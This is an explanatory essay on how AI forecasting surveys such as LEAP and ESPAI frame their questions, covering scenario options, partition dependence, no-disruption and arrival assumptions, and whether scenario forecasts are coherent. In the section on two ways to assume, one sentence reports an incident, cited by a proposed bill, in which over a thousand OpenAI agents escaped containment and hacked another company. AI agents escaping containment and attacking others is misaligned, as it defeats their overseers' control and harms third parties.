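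By early December the institute had corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately but may not describe the answers, because some experts may have made Mathers's mistake and given a probability instead of a share of panelists. Nobody knows how many did, so the 23% is an average of an unknown mixture of the two.

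Karger argued that the error did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid but thought this question mattered more than most of the 18. Few of the others concerned AI progress as a whole, and this was the closest LEAP had come to asking whether AI would soon transform the world.

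### The effect of offering three options

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Respondents chose from three, with no "none of these" option, and even the slow scenario includes household robots and AI that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Bouchard saw this as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and would have made the lowest option a world in which progress more or less stalls. Tetlock and colleagues (2026) also used the scenarios when they asked for economic forecasts that assume "rapid" progress.

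Murphy and Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the words "best matching" cover the gap. If AI stalls, the slow scenario is still the closest of the three, so "slow" means "slow or slower" and "rapid" means "rapid or faster". That makes the options complete, but they can still influence respondents. Someone who reads that robots loading dishwashers would be slow progress may conclude that the survey's designers regard this as the least one should expect.

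In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that when people divide probability among a list of options, their answers lean toward an equal share for each. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how the list divides up the possibilities, an effect Fox and Clemen called partition dependence. They suggested that people start from an even split and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

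A simple version of the idea mixes a person's real belief p with an even split over n options:

stated probability = w/n + (1 − w) × p,

where w is the weight on the even split. Suppose Maria believes there is a 20% chance of slow progress or less, a 70% chance of moderate progress and a 10% chance of rapid progress or more, and that w is 0.3. Adding a fourth option at either end changes her answers, although her beliefs stay the same.

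| Options on the form | Slow or less | Moderate | Rapid or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 24% | 59% | 17% |
| The same three plus "almost no progress" | 29% | 56.5% | 14.5% |
| The same three plus "faster than rapid" | 21.5% | 56.5% | 22% |

The weight is invented, and Fox and Clemen studied probabilities rather than shares of a vote, although respondents who misread LEAP's question were giving probabilities. LEAP's results are consistent with such a bias. The public expected 26% of the panel to choose "rapid", while experts expected 23% and superforecasters 14%. On most comparable LEAP questions, the public expected less progress than the experts did. The exception could be due to a pull toward one third that is strongest among the least informed, or to the public finding the rapid scenario easier to believe than forecasts about particular technologies.

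Tereick argued that the results are evidence against a large effect, because respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had thought it demanded a lot. Bouchard answered that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. If respondents had given "slow" 95%, a defender could equally have said that they had seen through the framing. Bouchard seems right. AI Impacts found the difference between tasks and occupations in ESPAI only because it asked about both, and LEAP could settle this dispute by giving a random half of the panel a fourth, slower scenario.

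People also disagree about whether the slow scenario assumes too much progress. Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached it in 2025. Bouchard cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard also cited a Morgan Stanley analyst who thought robots for household chores were about a decade away. Both comparisons are a little unfair, because LEAP's slow scenario requires only a robot that works in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.

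Software has moved faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) cites a result from METR, an independent evaluator: in May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 80% success on software tasks that take a person about three hours. The slow scenario requires success on only half of eight-hour jobs, so its software condition was probably within reach, if not already met, more than four years early. The robots may still be years away, so a panelist voting in 2030 could well face an uneven result that none of the answer options lets them record.

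### The case for panel verdicts

The strongest reason to ask forecasters what a panel will say is that researchers can check the answers. The LEAP team wants to learn which groups forecast well, which requires comparing their forecasts with an outcome. That isn't possible for every question in its survey. For example, the first wave also asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with past technologies, on a scale running from a leading brand of windscreen wipers to the rise of humans. This question covers a much wider range of outcomes than the three scenarios do, but the LEAP team says it will never score the answers because the scale is too subjective.

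Karger's second reason involves a hypothetical stubborn expert, Bob, who will say in 2030 that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's opinion of AI is of little use, but his forecast of what his colleagues will say may still be informative, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. One reader of titotal's post added that people may answer more honestly about others than about themselves, which is why some surveys ask what other people think about embarrassing subjects.

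titotal's reply to Karger was that a single answer can't separate the two things Bob knows about. If he says 50%, he may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it, or he may think that the panel votes at random. Karger trusts a panel's judgment more than any one expert's, which is reasonable when "rapid" has no meaning beyond what informed people would call rapid. But someone who accepts this still needs to know whether 23% describes a lasting minority or a small chance of consensus.

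Evidence that the method works elsewhere is encouraging but indirect. When the truth is unavailable, researchers can reward forecasters by comparing their answers with other people's. In one such method, reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more the better they predict another group's forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a 2021 study of reciprocal scoring by Karger and colleagues found that pooled expert forecasts of a similar kind were accurate in hindsight. But forecasters in those exercises predict what others currently believe about a quantity, whereas LEAP's panelists have to predict how people will describe the state of AI five years later, in a vote that hasn't taken place.

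The scoring also creates a small conflict of interest, because some of the 2025 forecasters will vote in 2030. An expert who predicted a large share for "rapid" would score better if the share turned out large. But on a panel of about 300, one vote moves the result by only about a third of a percentage point, so the temptation should be weak unless many panelists act on it.

A panel can settle a question without respondents having to forecast what share of its members will agree. LEAP asks for the probability that AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. If the extent of AI's help is in doubt, five mathematicians in the relevant field will decide by majority vote. Respondents give only a probability, and the vote appears in the resolution details. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar design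 in spring 2026, when it asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. An answer of 60% to either question means a 60% chance of a definite event, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the judges.

Asking what share of experts will agree makes more sense when disagreement is itself the subject. In its second survey, LEAP asked what percentage of its experts would agree in 2030 that AI systems had certain serious weaknesses, such as making up facts or lacking long-term memory. How serious a weakness is is a matter of degree, so a forecast that 40% of experts will still call made-up facts a serious weakness is useful even if no one converts it into a probability.

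titotal proposed splitting the question about the three scenarios into three parts. Respondents would first give their own probability for each scenario, then the probability that each would be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the second and third answers but not the first. Most readers thought they had been asked the first question, to which Maria would answer 0% and Daniel 25%.

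## Assuming no disruption and assuming arrival

ESPAI respondents forecast when HLMI will arrive, assuming that science continues without major disruption. In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive, assuming that it does so before 2100. Each assumption excludes futures in which the machines arrive late or never, so it should produce earlier dates than the same people would give without it. The difference is probably a few years for the no-disruption assumption and about seven years for LEAP's arrival assumption, where it increases quickly with doubt that the machines will ever exist.

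There is a reasonable case for asking forecasters to assume no disruption. AI researchers know a great deal about machine learning but little more than other well-read people about wars and legislation. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI. The assumption keeps the question close to what respondents know, but readers who want to know when machine intelligence will actually arrive have to account for wars and legislation themselves.

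### From catastrophe to disruption

An early version of the clause appeared on a paper questionnaire at a machine intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Such machines had to be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

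That clause excludes only futures in which a global catastrophe halts progress. The forecast would still cover a world war that slowed research for a decade without stopping it.

Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts from 2011, probably into 2012, asked them to assume much more. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), the conditions were "beneficial political and economic development" and no catastrophe that halts progress. The twenty who gave full numerical answers had a median 50% date of 2035. AI Impacts' summary of the assumption, "business as usual", is too broad, because it includes recessions and bad governments, which Kruel's wording excludes. The early date can't be attributed to the assumption alone, because his milestone covered only science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

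In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a phrase ESPAI later copied word for word. They called the 2011 question "quite similar" to theirs and had tried to keep the answers comparable, but the new wording is broader. It also rules out disruptions that are not catastrophes and do not stop anything, and it concerns "human scientific activity", which is much broader than progress in AI.

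The word "negative" makes the clause one-sided. Respondents set aside wars that would slow research, but they may still allow for surprises that would speed it up, such as AI systems that do much of the research themselves. An assumption that science continues at its present pace would exclude both.

| Survey | What respondents assumed | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
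| Kruel, 2011–12 | The same, plus beneficial political and economic development | 2035 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | No major negative disruption to human scientific activity | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | The same as Müller and Bostrom | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | Nothing about disruption | 2116 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that the machines exist | 2050 |

Researchers have usually reported the clause. AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 survey noted beside the HLMI date that the estimates depended on it. The abstract of the 2023 results opens its HLMI forecast with "If science continues undisrupted". This is slightly stricter than the wording respondents read, which allowed minor disruption. The next sentence correctly gives the FAOL dates with no condition, since the FAOL question had none, but a reader could easily assume the "if" still applies.

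### What counts as a disruption

ESPAI does not specify which events the clause excludes. A nuclear war would clearly be excluded under any of the wordings, but most events that might delay AI are harder to classify.

| Event | "No global catastrophe halts progress" | "Without major negative disruption" |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Excluded | Excluded |
| A pandemic that closes laboratories for a year | Probably still in the forecast | Unclear |
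| A collapse in funding for AI | Still in the forecast | Unclear |
| A law that bans the most advanced AI | Still in the forecast | Unclear |
| A halt to building data centers | Still in the forecast | Probably still in the forecast |

AI has been through "winters", periods in which sponsors lost interest and funding collapsed. British support for the field, for example, shrank after the critical Lighthill Report of 1973. Physicists and biologists went on working, so "human scientific activity" as a whole continued. A respondent who reads the clause literally should therefore allow for another AI winter in her HLMI forecast. One who thinks the clause is there to isolate the technical question will leave winters out and give an earlier date, even if the two agree about everything else.

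A legal pause is even more ambiguous. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) adds that the United States would seek international agreements to prevent the development of such systems anywhere. HLMI would easily meet the definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), which includes AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

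Suppose Maria, the invented respondent, thinks there is a 20% chance that a law like this will pass in the 2030s. To know whether her forecast should allow for it, she must decide whether a ban on one technology disrupts "scientific activity" and what "negative" means. The bill would plainly be bad for research on superintelligence, but Sanders and Casar think it would be good for the world, and someone who agrees with them could fairly say that the disruption was not negative.

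A temporary pause would move every later date on her curve back by its length, while a permanent ban that held worldwide would limit the probability that HLMI ever exists. Under the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", she can ignore a ban on deploying HLMI, but a ban on developing it could stop the research that would make it feasible.

Most people would not call smaller measures a "major" disruption. Dharna Noor's Guardian article *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes a proposed moratorium on building AI data centers, which lawmakers presented as a way to allow time for federal rules. Laboratories could keep using their existing data centers, and nobody would stop their research projects, but progress would slow if it depends on ever more computing power.

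LEAP's forecasts give an idea of how much depends on what counts as a disruption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put a 50% chance on the US, the UK or the EU restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and 75% by 2034. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put a 15% chance on a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Spread evenly over the years, these forecasts come to roughly 15% a year for a restriction and 0.2% a year for a catastrophe. A clause that ruled out any restriction would therefore exclude most of the futures that experts expect, while one that ruled out only catastrophes would exclude very few.

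The restriction question also shows how much detail a checkable definition of "disruption" needs. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both. ESPAI's clause has no such criteria, since nobody will ever score the forecasts against it.

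### Two ways to assume

Even respondents who agree on what a disruption is can understand "assume" differently. One might take every possible future and imagine it with any disruptions removed, while another considers only the futures in which none would occur. Their forecasts will match if disruptions happen at random, but can differ if disruptions depend on AI progress. A ban on AI, for example, is most likely when AI is advancing fast. The announcement of the Sanders and Casar bill cited an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked another company, according to Axios.

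Suppose Maria sees two equally likely futures. In the fast one, HLMI arrives by 2040 unless governments stop it, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that they will. In the slow one, HLMI doesn't arrive by 2040 and no government bans it.

- With no assumption, her probability of HLMI by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.
- If she imagines that governments never interfere, it is 50%.
- If she keeps only the futures without a ban, it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%.

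The third figure is the strict conditional probability. It is lower than the second because the absence of a ban is a sign that AI has been advancing slowly. Most respondents probably estimate something like the second figure, which is easier to imagine and seems closer to the purpose of the clause. The second figure gives an earlier date than the third, so converting the published forecast with the usual formula for conditional probabilities would correct too little.

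### What the clause could be worth

ESPAI never asked how likely a disruption is, so the effect of the clause has to be worked out from assumptions. The simplest starts from a constant yearly chance of arrival. If HLMI doesn't exist yet, let it have the same chance λ of arriving in every year. The probability that it has arrived within t years is then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

The 2023 survey's forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24. With λ at about 2.9% a year, the formula gives 11% and 50%, so a single value of λ fits both forecasts well.

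Next, let there be a yearly chance s that progress stops for good before HLMI arrives. Arrival and the stop are now in a race, and the probability that HLMI wins it within t years is

P(t) = λ / (λ + s) × (1 − e^(−(λ + s)t)).

The fraction at the front is the probability that HLMI ever arrives. If s is 1% a year, the fraction is 2.9 / 3.9, or about 74%, and the curve levels off there instead of rising to 100%.

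| Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Chance of a stop within 24 years | Chance of HLMI by 2047 | 50% date | Chance that HLMI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 2047 (24 years) | 100% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 47% | 2049 (26 years) | 85% |
| 1% | 21% | 45% | 2052 (29 years) | 74% |
| 2% | 38% | 41% | 2061 (38 years) | 59% |
| 2.9% | 50% | 38% | 2116 (93 years) | 50% |

The chances of a stop in the second column assume that HLMI doesn't arrive first.

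As the assumed risk of a stop rises, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls steadily, while the 50% date moves slowly at first and then very fast. When the curve levels off only a little above 50%, it takes decades to cover the last few points to 50%, so a small disagreement about the risk of a stop can become a large one about the date. Between the last two rows, the chance of HLMI by 2047 drops by only three points, but the 50% date moves by 55 years.

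LEAP's figure for global catastrophes falls near the top of the table, where a risk of 0.2% a year moves the 50% date from 24 years to about 25. This probably overstates the delay, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without ending science for good. In addition, in a world of rapid progress, the experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI itself, and some of those AI catastrophes would come after HLMI, too late to delay it.

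Temporary interruptions add a little more. A ten-year worldwide pause that began immediately would move the date from 24 years away to 34. If Maria gives such a pause a 20% chance, her 50% date moves by about two years. At a 50% chance, it moves by about five. With a little added for funding collapses and wars, a reader who wanted to undo the no-disruption clause might reasonably move the date from 2047 to around 2050.

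The HLMI forecast leads to the FAOL date of 2116 only if the yearly chance of a permanent stop to progress is about 2.9%, almost exactly the yearly chance of HLMI. At that rate, there is an even chance that progress ends forever within 24 years. AI researchers as a group seem unlikely to believe this.

The near-term forecasts are even stronger evidence against the clause as an explanation. A yearly chance of stopping has little effect in the first few years. Even at 2.9% a year, the 10% date for HLMI stays within four years of the survey, whereas the 10% date for FAOL was 14 years away. Delaying the HLMI date that long would take a yearly chance of about 25%, and the probability of HLMI would then never rise much above 10%. No constant chance of stopping can produce both FAOL dates, so most of the gap between tasks and occupations must have another cause.

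The constant yearly chance of arrival is a simplifying assumption. Some people think that HLMI needs several decades of work and is very unlikely before then, in which case its yearly chance should start low and rise. At the opposite extreme from a constant chance, Maria is certain that the work will take exactly 24 years. With a 1% yearly chance of a permanent stop, she has a 79% chance of HLMI, all of it in 2047, so her 50% date stays at 2047. If the yearly chance of a stop is above 2.9%, she has no 50% date. A permanent stop therefore has to be about as likely as not by 2047 before the 50% date moves very far, whichever shape the curve has.

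### What the surveys can tell

No published survey appears to have included the no-disruption clause for only a random half of its respondents. Comparing ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL questions doesn't show the clause's effect, because the questions differ in too many other ways.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a comparison. In the question text printed in its appendix, the definition for people who had also answered in 2016 ends with the no-disruption clause, but the definition for the new sample omits it. The main text also mentions the assumption only for the returning group. Unless the clause appeared elsewhere on the form, the new sample forecast when its milestone would arrive without being told to assume no disruption.

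The clause should have made the returning group's dates earlier, but their 50% date was 16 years later than the new sample's. The returning group was also asked about a stricter milestone, and the two groups differed in other ways. Some people in the new sample completed a corrected form between 10 and 14 March 2020, the week the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

The comparison couldn't detect an effect of a few years, because the returning group's forecast date had moved by 14 years since 2016 even though the wording hadn't changed. AI Impacts warned in 2022 that much of the 2019 data was not directly comparable with its own because Zhang and colleagues had reworded so many questions.

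The clause may also have no effect on respondents. People who are asked about technology tend to picture a world much like the present one, and telling them to ignore war changes nothing if they never considered it. In that case, the FAOL respondents made the same assumption without being told to. Mentioning disruption could even remind some people of dangers they would have overlooked, making them more cautious rather than less.

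A random test of the no-disruption clause would need many people because the likely effect is small. The 1,714 usable HLMI answers from 2023 would have allowed about 857 in each half, which might be enough to rule out a large effect but perhaps not to measure one of two or three years. A direct question would need fewer people. ESPAI could ask each person how likely a major disruption to AI research is within 20 years and how long it would last. Analysts could then remove the condition from that person's forecast without guessing, and the answers would also show what respondents think the clause excludes.

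### Assuming that the machines arrive

An arrival condition excludes a different set of futures. Respondents suppose that the event happens, however likely they think it is, and then answer a question about it. Sandberg and Bostrom used one in 2011, when they asked what type of organisation would develop human-level machine intelligence first and told respondents to assume that such a development is possible. Someone who thinks it impossible can still answer, but her answer doesn't show what she expects.

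ESPAI's questions about what follows HLMI assume that HLMI has arrived. One of them produced a median 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. A forecast for a particular year must also account for the chance that HLMI arrives in time. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the 60% holds whenever it arrives, then such machines have at least a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of existing by 2077. The 30% still depends on the no-disruption clause, because the 2047 date does.

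Respondents don't seem to do this kind of multiplication. ESPAI asked how likely an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction would be if HLMI exists. It also asked, without assuming HLMI, how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similar loss of human power. Someone who doubts that HLMI will arrive should give a lower probability on the second question, unless they also fear weaker AI. In 2022 the medians were both 5%. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of the extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists, and between 41% and 51% gave more than a 10% chance on the extinction questions that didn't assume HLMI. Either most respondents take HLMI's eventual arrival for granted, or the condition has little effect on their answers.

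LEAP put its arrival condition into the timing question itself. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it does. The system has to be commercially available and meet two criteria:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks that the job involves.
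- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is an easier milestone than HLMI in most respects. It excludes physical work, requires success on only 90% of the tasks in each job, and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. It is harder in one respect, because the machine must beat a 90th-percentile professional instead of an unspecified "human worker". A footnote in the post with the results describes the milestone as a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher and vaguer standard.

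The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming that they do, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median forecast under the same assumption was 2047. That year happens to match ESPAI's best-known forecast, which assumes no disruption but does not assume arrival.

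### From 2050 to 2057

The Forecasting Research Institute's heading describes the result as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the condition that the event happens at all appears only in the text below. Removing that condition requires multiplying each conditional probability by the 80% chance that the event happens.

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Chance with nothing assumed |
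|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the probability of arrival. If that probability were 90% instead of 80%, the same dates would give a 50% year of about 2053. At 60%, the 50% year would fall in the 2070s, and below 50% there would be no such year before 2100, even though the conditional median would still be 2050. Quoting only the conditional date leaves out how likely arrival is.

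The calculation treats the medians as if one person had given them all, but the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the next. Two invented panels of three experts illustrate this.

| Panel | Chance before 2100 | Year, if it happens | Expert's own 50% year with nothing assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2040 | Soon after 2040 |
| A | 80% | 2050 | About 2057 |
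| A | 40% | 2070 | None before 2100 |
| B | 95% | 2070 | Soon after 2070 |
| B | 80% | 2040 | In the 2040s |
| B | 40% | 2050 | None before 2100 |

Both panels have a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. The middle expert's own date is about 2057 in panel A and soon after 2070 in panel B. Panel A seems more realistic, because people who doubt that machine intelligence will arrive at all probably also expect it later. That makes 2057 a fair estimate, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

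An expert who sees a 5% chance of artificial general intelligence this century still has to name a year for the conditional date, and that year counts as much as one named by an expert who is sure it will arrive. She may well choose an early year, reasoning that if the machines come at all, it will be because today's methods worked. Because of the cutoff, an expert who thinks 2120 is the most likely date has to give a year before 2100 or none at all, and her real opinion shows up only as a lower probability of arrival this century.

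The median expert's remaining 20% also covers several kinds of outcome. It includes futures in which the machines can't be built in time and futures in which a war or a ban prevents them, because the published question doesn't tell forecasters to assume no disruption. It also includes futures in which the machines exist but aren't for sale. If something like the Sanders and Casar bill became law, a laboratory might be able to build a system that meets LEAP's performance and cost criteria, but the answer would still be no because nobody could legally sell it. ESPAI's respondents would be told to disregard that obstacle. Because a panel decides the outcome, some of the 20% must also cover panels that disagree.

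### People who answer "never"

A survey can make its forecasts conditional on arrival without saying so, by leaving out people who think the machines won't come. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 2 ticked the "never" box for a 10% chance, 7 for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Those 28 think the probability will never reach 90%, but they don't necessarily think the machines are impossible, and most of them named a year for 50%.

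Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, as they note beside their results. This barely affects the 50% date, since 7 people in 170 can't move a median far. It matters more at 90%, where 28 people gave such answers. If those 28 count as later than any year on the form, the median of all 170 answers falls at about the 60% point of the 142 people who gave a year, instead of at their midpoint. That median is therefore later than the published 2075, though the summary figures aren't enough to calculate by how much. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that the experts' estimate rises "to a nine in ten chance by 2075", but this describes only the people who gave a year for 90%.

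In the smaller 2011 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, two of the 35 respondents implied that human-level machine intelligence would never arrive, and three more implied that its eventual probability lay between 50% and 90%. Together they make up 14% of the sample, close to the 16.5% who ticked "never" for the 90% date in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The other respondents' dates varied enormously. One person put the 90% date in the year 10,000, which counted as a date although in practice it is hard to tell from "never".

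When a form allows only one answer, many more people choose "never". At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers used a voting device to ask participants for the earliest date at which machines will be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, which Müller and Bostrom later published, 50 were for "never" and 50 for more than fifty years. The milestone was broader than the one in Müller and Bostrom's own survey, since "every aspect" might include feelings or consciousness, but the form also matters. Somebody who sees a 45% chance that it will never happen, and spreads the other 55% over several periods, would vote "never" because no other option is as likely. On Müller and Bostrom's form, the same person could have given a year for 10% and for 50%, and ticked "never" only for 90%.

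ESPAI has no such box, and its fitted curves always reach 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same type of curve in 2019, suspected that this partly explained why some of their combined forecasts rose so steeply, and advised caution about the far end. A respondent who gives HLMI a 5% chance in 10 years, 10% in 20 and 15% in 40 may believe that the probability will never exceed 20%, but the fitted curve still gives her a date at which it reaches 50%.

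LEAP's two-part question avoids this problem. A respondent who thinks the probability will never rise above 20% can say so, then give a year for the case in which she is wrong. If ESPAI asked respondents for the probability that HLMI will ever exist before asking when, the analysts could level off each curve at that probability.

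## Forecasts conditional on a described scenario

LEAP's arrival condition divides possible futures into two groups and yields a date for only one of them. Some researchers instead describe several scenarios and ask experts how likely each one is and what they forecast under it.

Suppose researchers describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then ask for the probability that machines will be able to do every task by 2040. Maria and Daniel answer as follows.

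| Scenario | Maria's chance of the scenario | Daniel's chance of the scenario | Chance of HLMI by 2040 in that scenario (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Moderate | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| Rapid | 15% | 40% | 80% |

Maria's overall probability should be 0.40 × 5% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.15 × 80%, or 23%. Daniel's should be 42%. An ordinary survey would record only those two numbers, so a reader couldn't tell that Maria and Daniel agree about what each kind of progress would lead to and differ only over how fast AI will improve before 2030.

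If the scenarios cover every possible future and don't overlap, then for any event A

P(A) = P(A|S₁)P(S₁) + P(A|S₂)P(S₂) + P(A|S₃)P(S₃).

Researchers can use this rule to check whether a person's answers are coherent. If Maria had put her overall probability at 10%, she would have contradicted herself, because the rapid scenario alone contributes 12 percentage points.

The rule works for probabilities and averages but not for 50% dates. Suppose Maria is sure that HLMI will arrive in 2030 in one scenario and in 2130 in the other, and gives the first scenario a 60% chance. The weighted average of the dates is 2070, but her 50% date is 2030, because she sees a 60% chance that HLMI will exist by then. Checking timelines this way requires probabilities for fixed years.

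### Whether the answers add up

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this design for the US economy. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress much like LEAP's, and estimated the probability that each would be a panel's most common choice at the end of 2030. They then forecast each economic outcome four times, once without assuming a scenario and once under each of the three.

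On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) up to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47,

which is very close to the 2.5% that they forecast with nothing assumed. Some other outcomes fit less well.

| Economists' forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | With nothing assumed |
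|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth in output per hour worked | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Share of work hours that generative AI assists | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

In the last three rows, the forecast that assumes no scenario is closer to the slow scenario than the weighted average is. This doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent, because the calculation mixes the group's medians with its average probabilities. The forecasts of AI use are also probably skewed, with a few very high values that raise the average but not the median.

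Individual answers give a better test, and many people failed a simple one. An unconditional forecast, which assumes no particular scenario, has to lie between the lowest and highest of the same person's three scenario forecasts. Karger and colleagues dropped answers that broke this rule. For GDP growth up to 2030, they kept 66 of the 69 economists but only 295 of the 401 members of the public. For total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital, they kept 210 members of the public when they required coherent forecasts for both 2030 and 2050. The comparison favors the experts, because the researchers had contacted them, but not the public, about inconsistent answers and invited corrections. Some people may also have taken "unconditional" to mean "without AI", which would put their forecast outside the range.

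Karger and colleagues also compared each person's overall forecast with the weighted average, but their published rule flags a difference only if it is more than five times the overall forecast. A forecaster who expected 2.5% growth overall would be flagged only if their weighted average was above 15% or below −10%, so the rule could catch little except typing errors.

A person's conditional and overall forecasts can also contradict each other in their spread. Suppose Daniel, who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, thinks growth would have a 50% chance of exceeding 4% if it happens. The overall chance of growth above 4% must then be at least 20%, so he can't consistently put it at 10%. Karger and colleagues fitted curves to each person's low, middle and high estimates and found that 11% to 21% of the economists' answers were incoherent in roughly this way, depending on the question and the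 year. The choice of curve may explain some of these cases.

Incoherent forecasts also tend to be less accurate. In 2011 Guanchun Wang and colleagues analysed nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events in the 2008 US presidential election. They got more accurate combined forecasts by adjusting the answers until they were consistent, and by giving more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. There seems to be no comparable test for forecasts about AI.

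Scenario forecasts can also show what experts disagree about. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about AI, not economics. Karger and colleagues tested what explained the variance in economists' forecasts of 2030 GDP growth. Most of it came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3%. The second figure understates disagreement about the pace of AI, because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, on which the economists differed most. But the growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so a rough correction adds about 2% of the total variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario remains much larger.

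### One scenario, several readings

Any description of a scenario leaves gaps, and forecasters fill them in differently. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029.

The researchers measured progress in "effective compute". The increase from one model to a newer one is the factor by which developers would have to multiply the older model's computing power to match the newer model without improving the algorithms. Doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency therefore counts as a fourfold increase. A threefold acceleration means that some two-year period before 2029 brings as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

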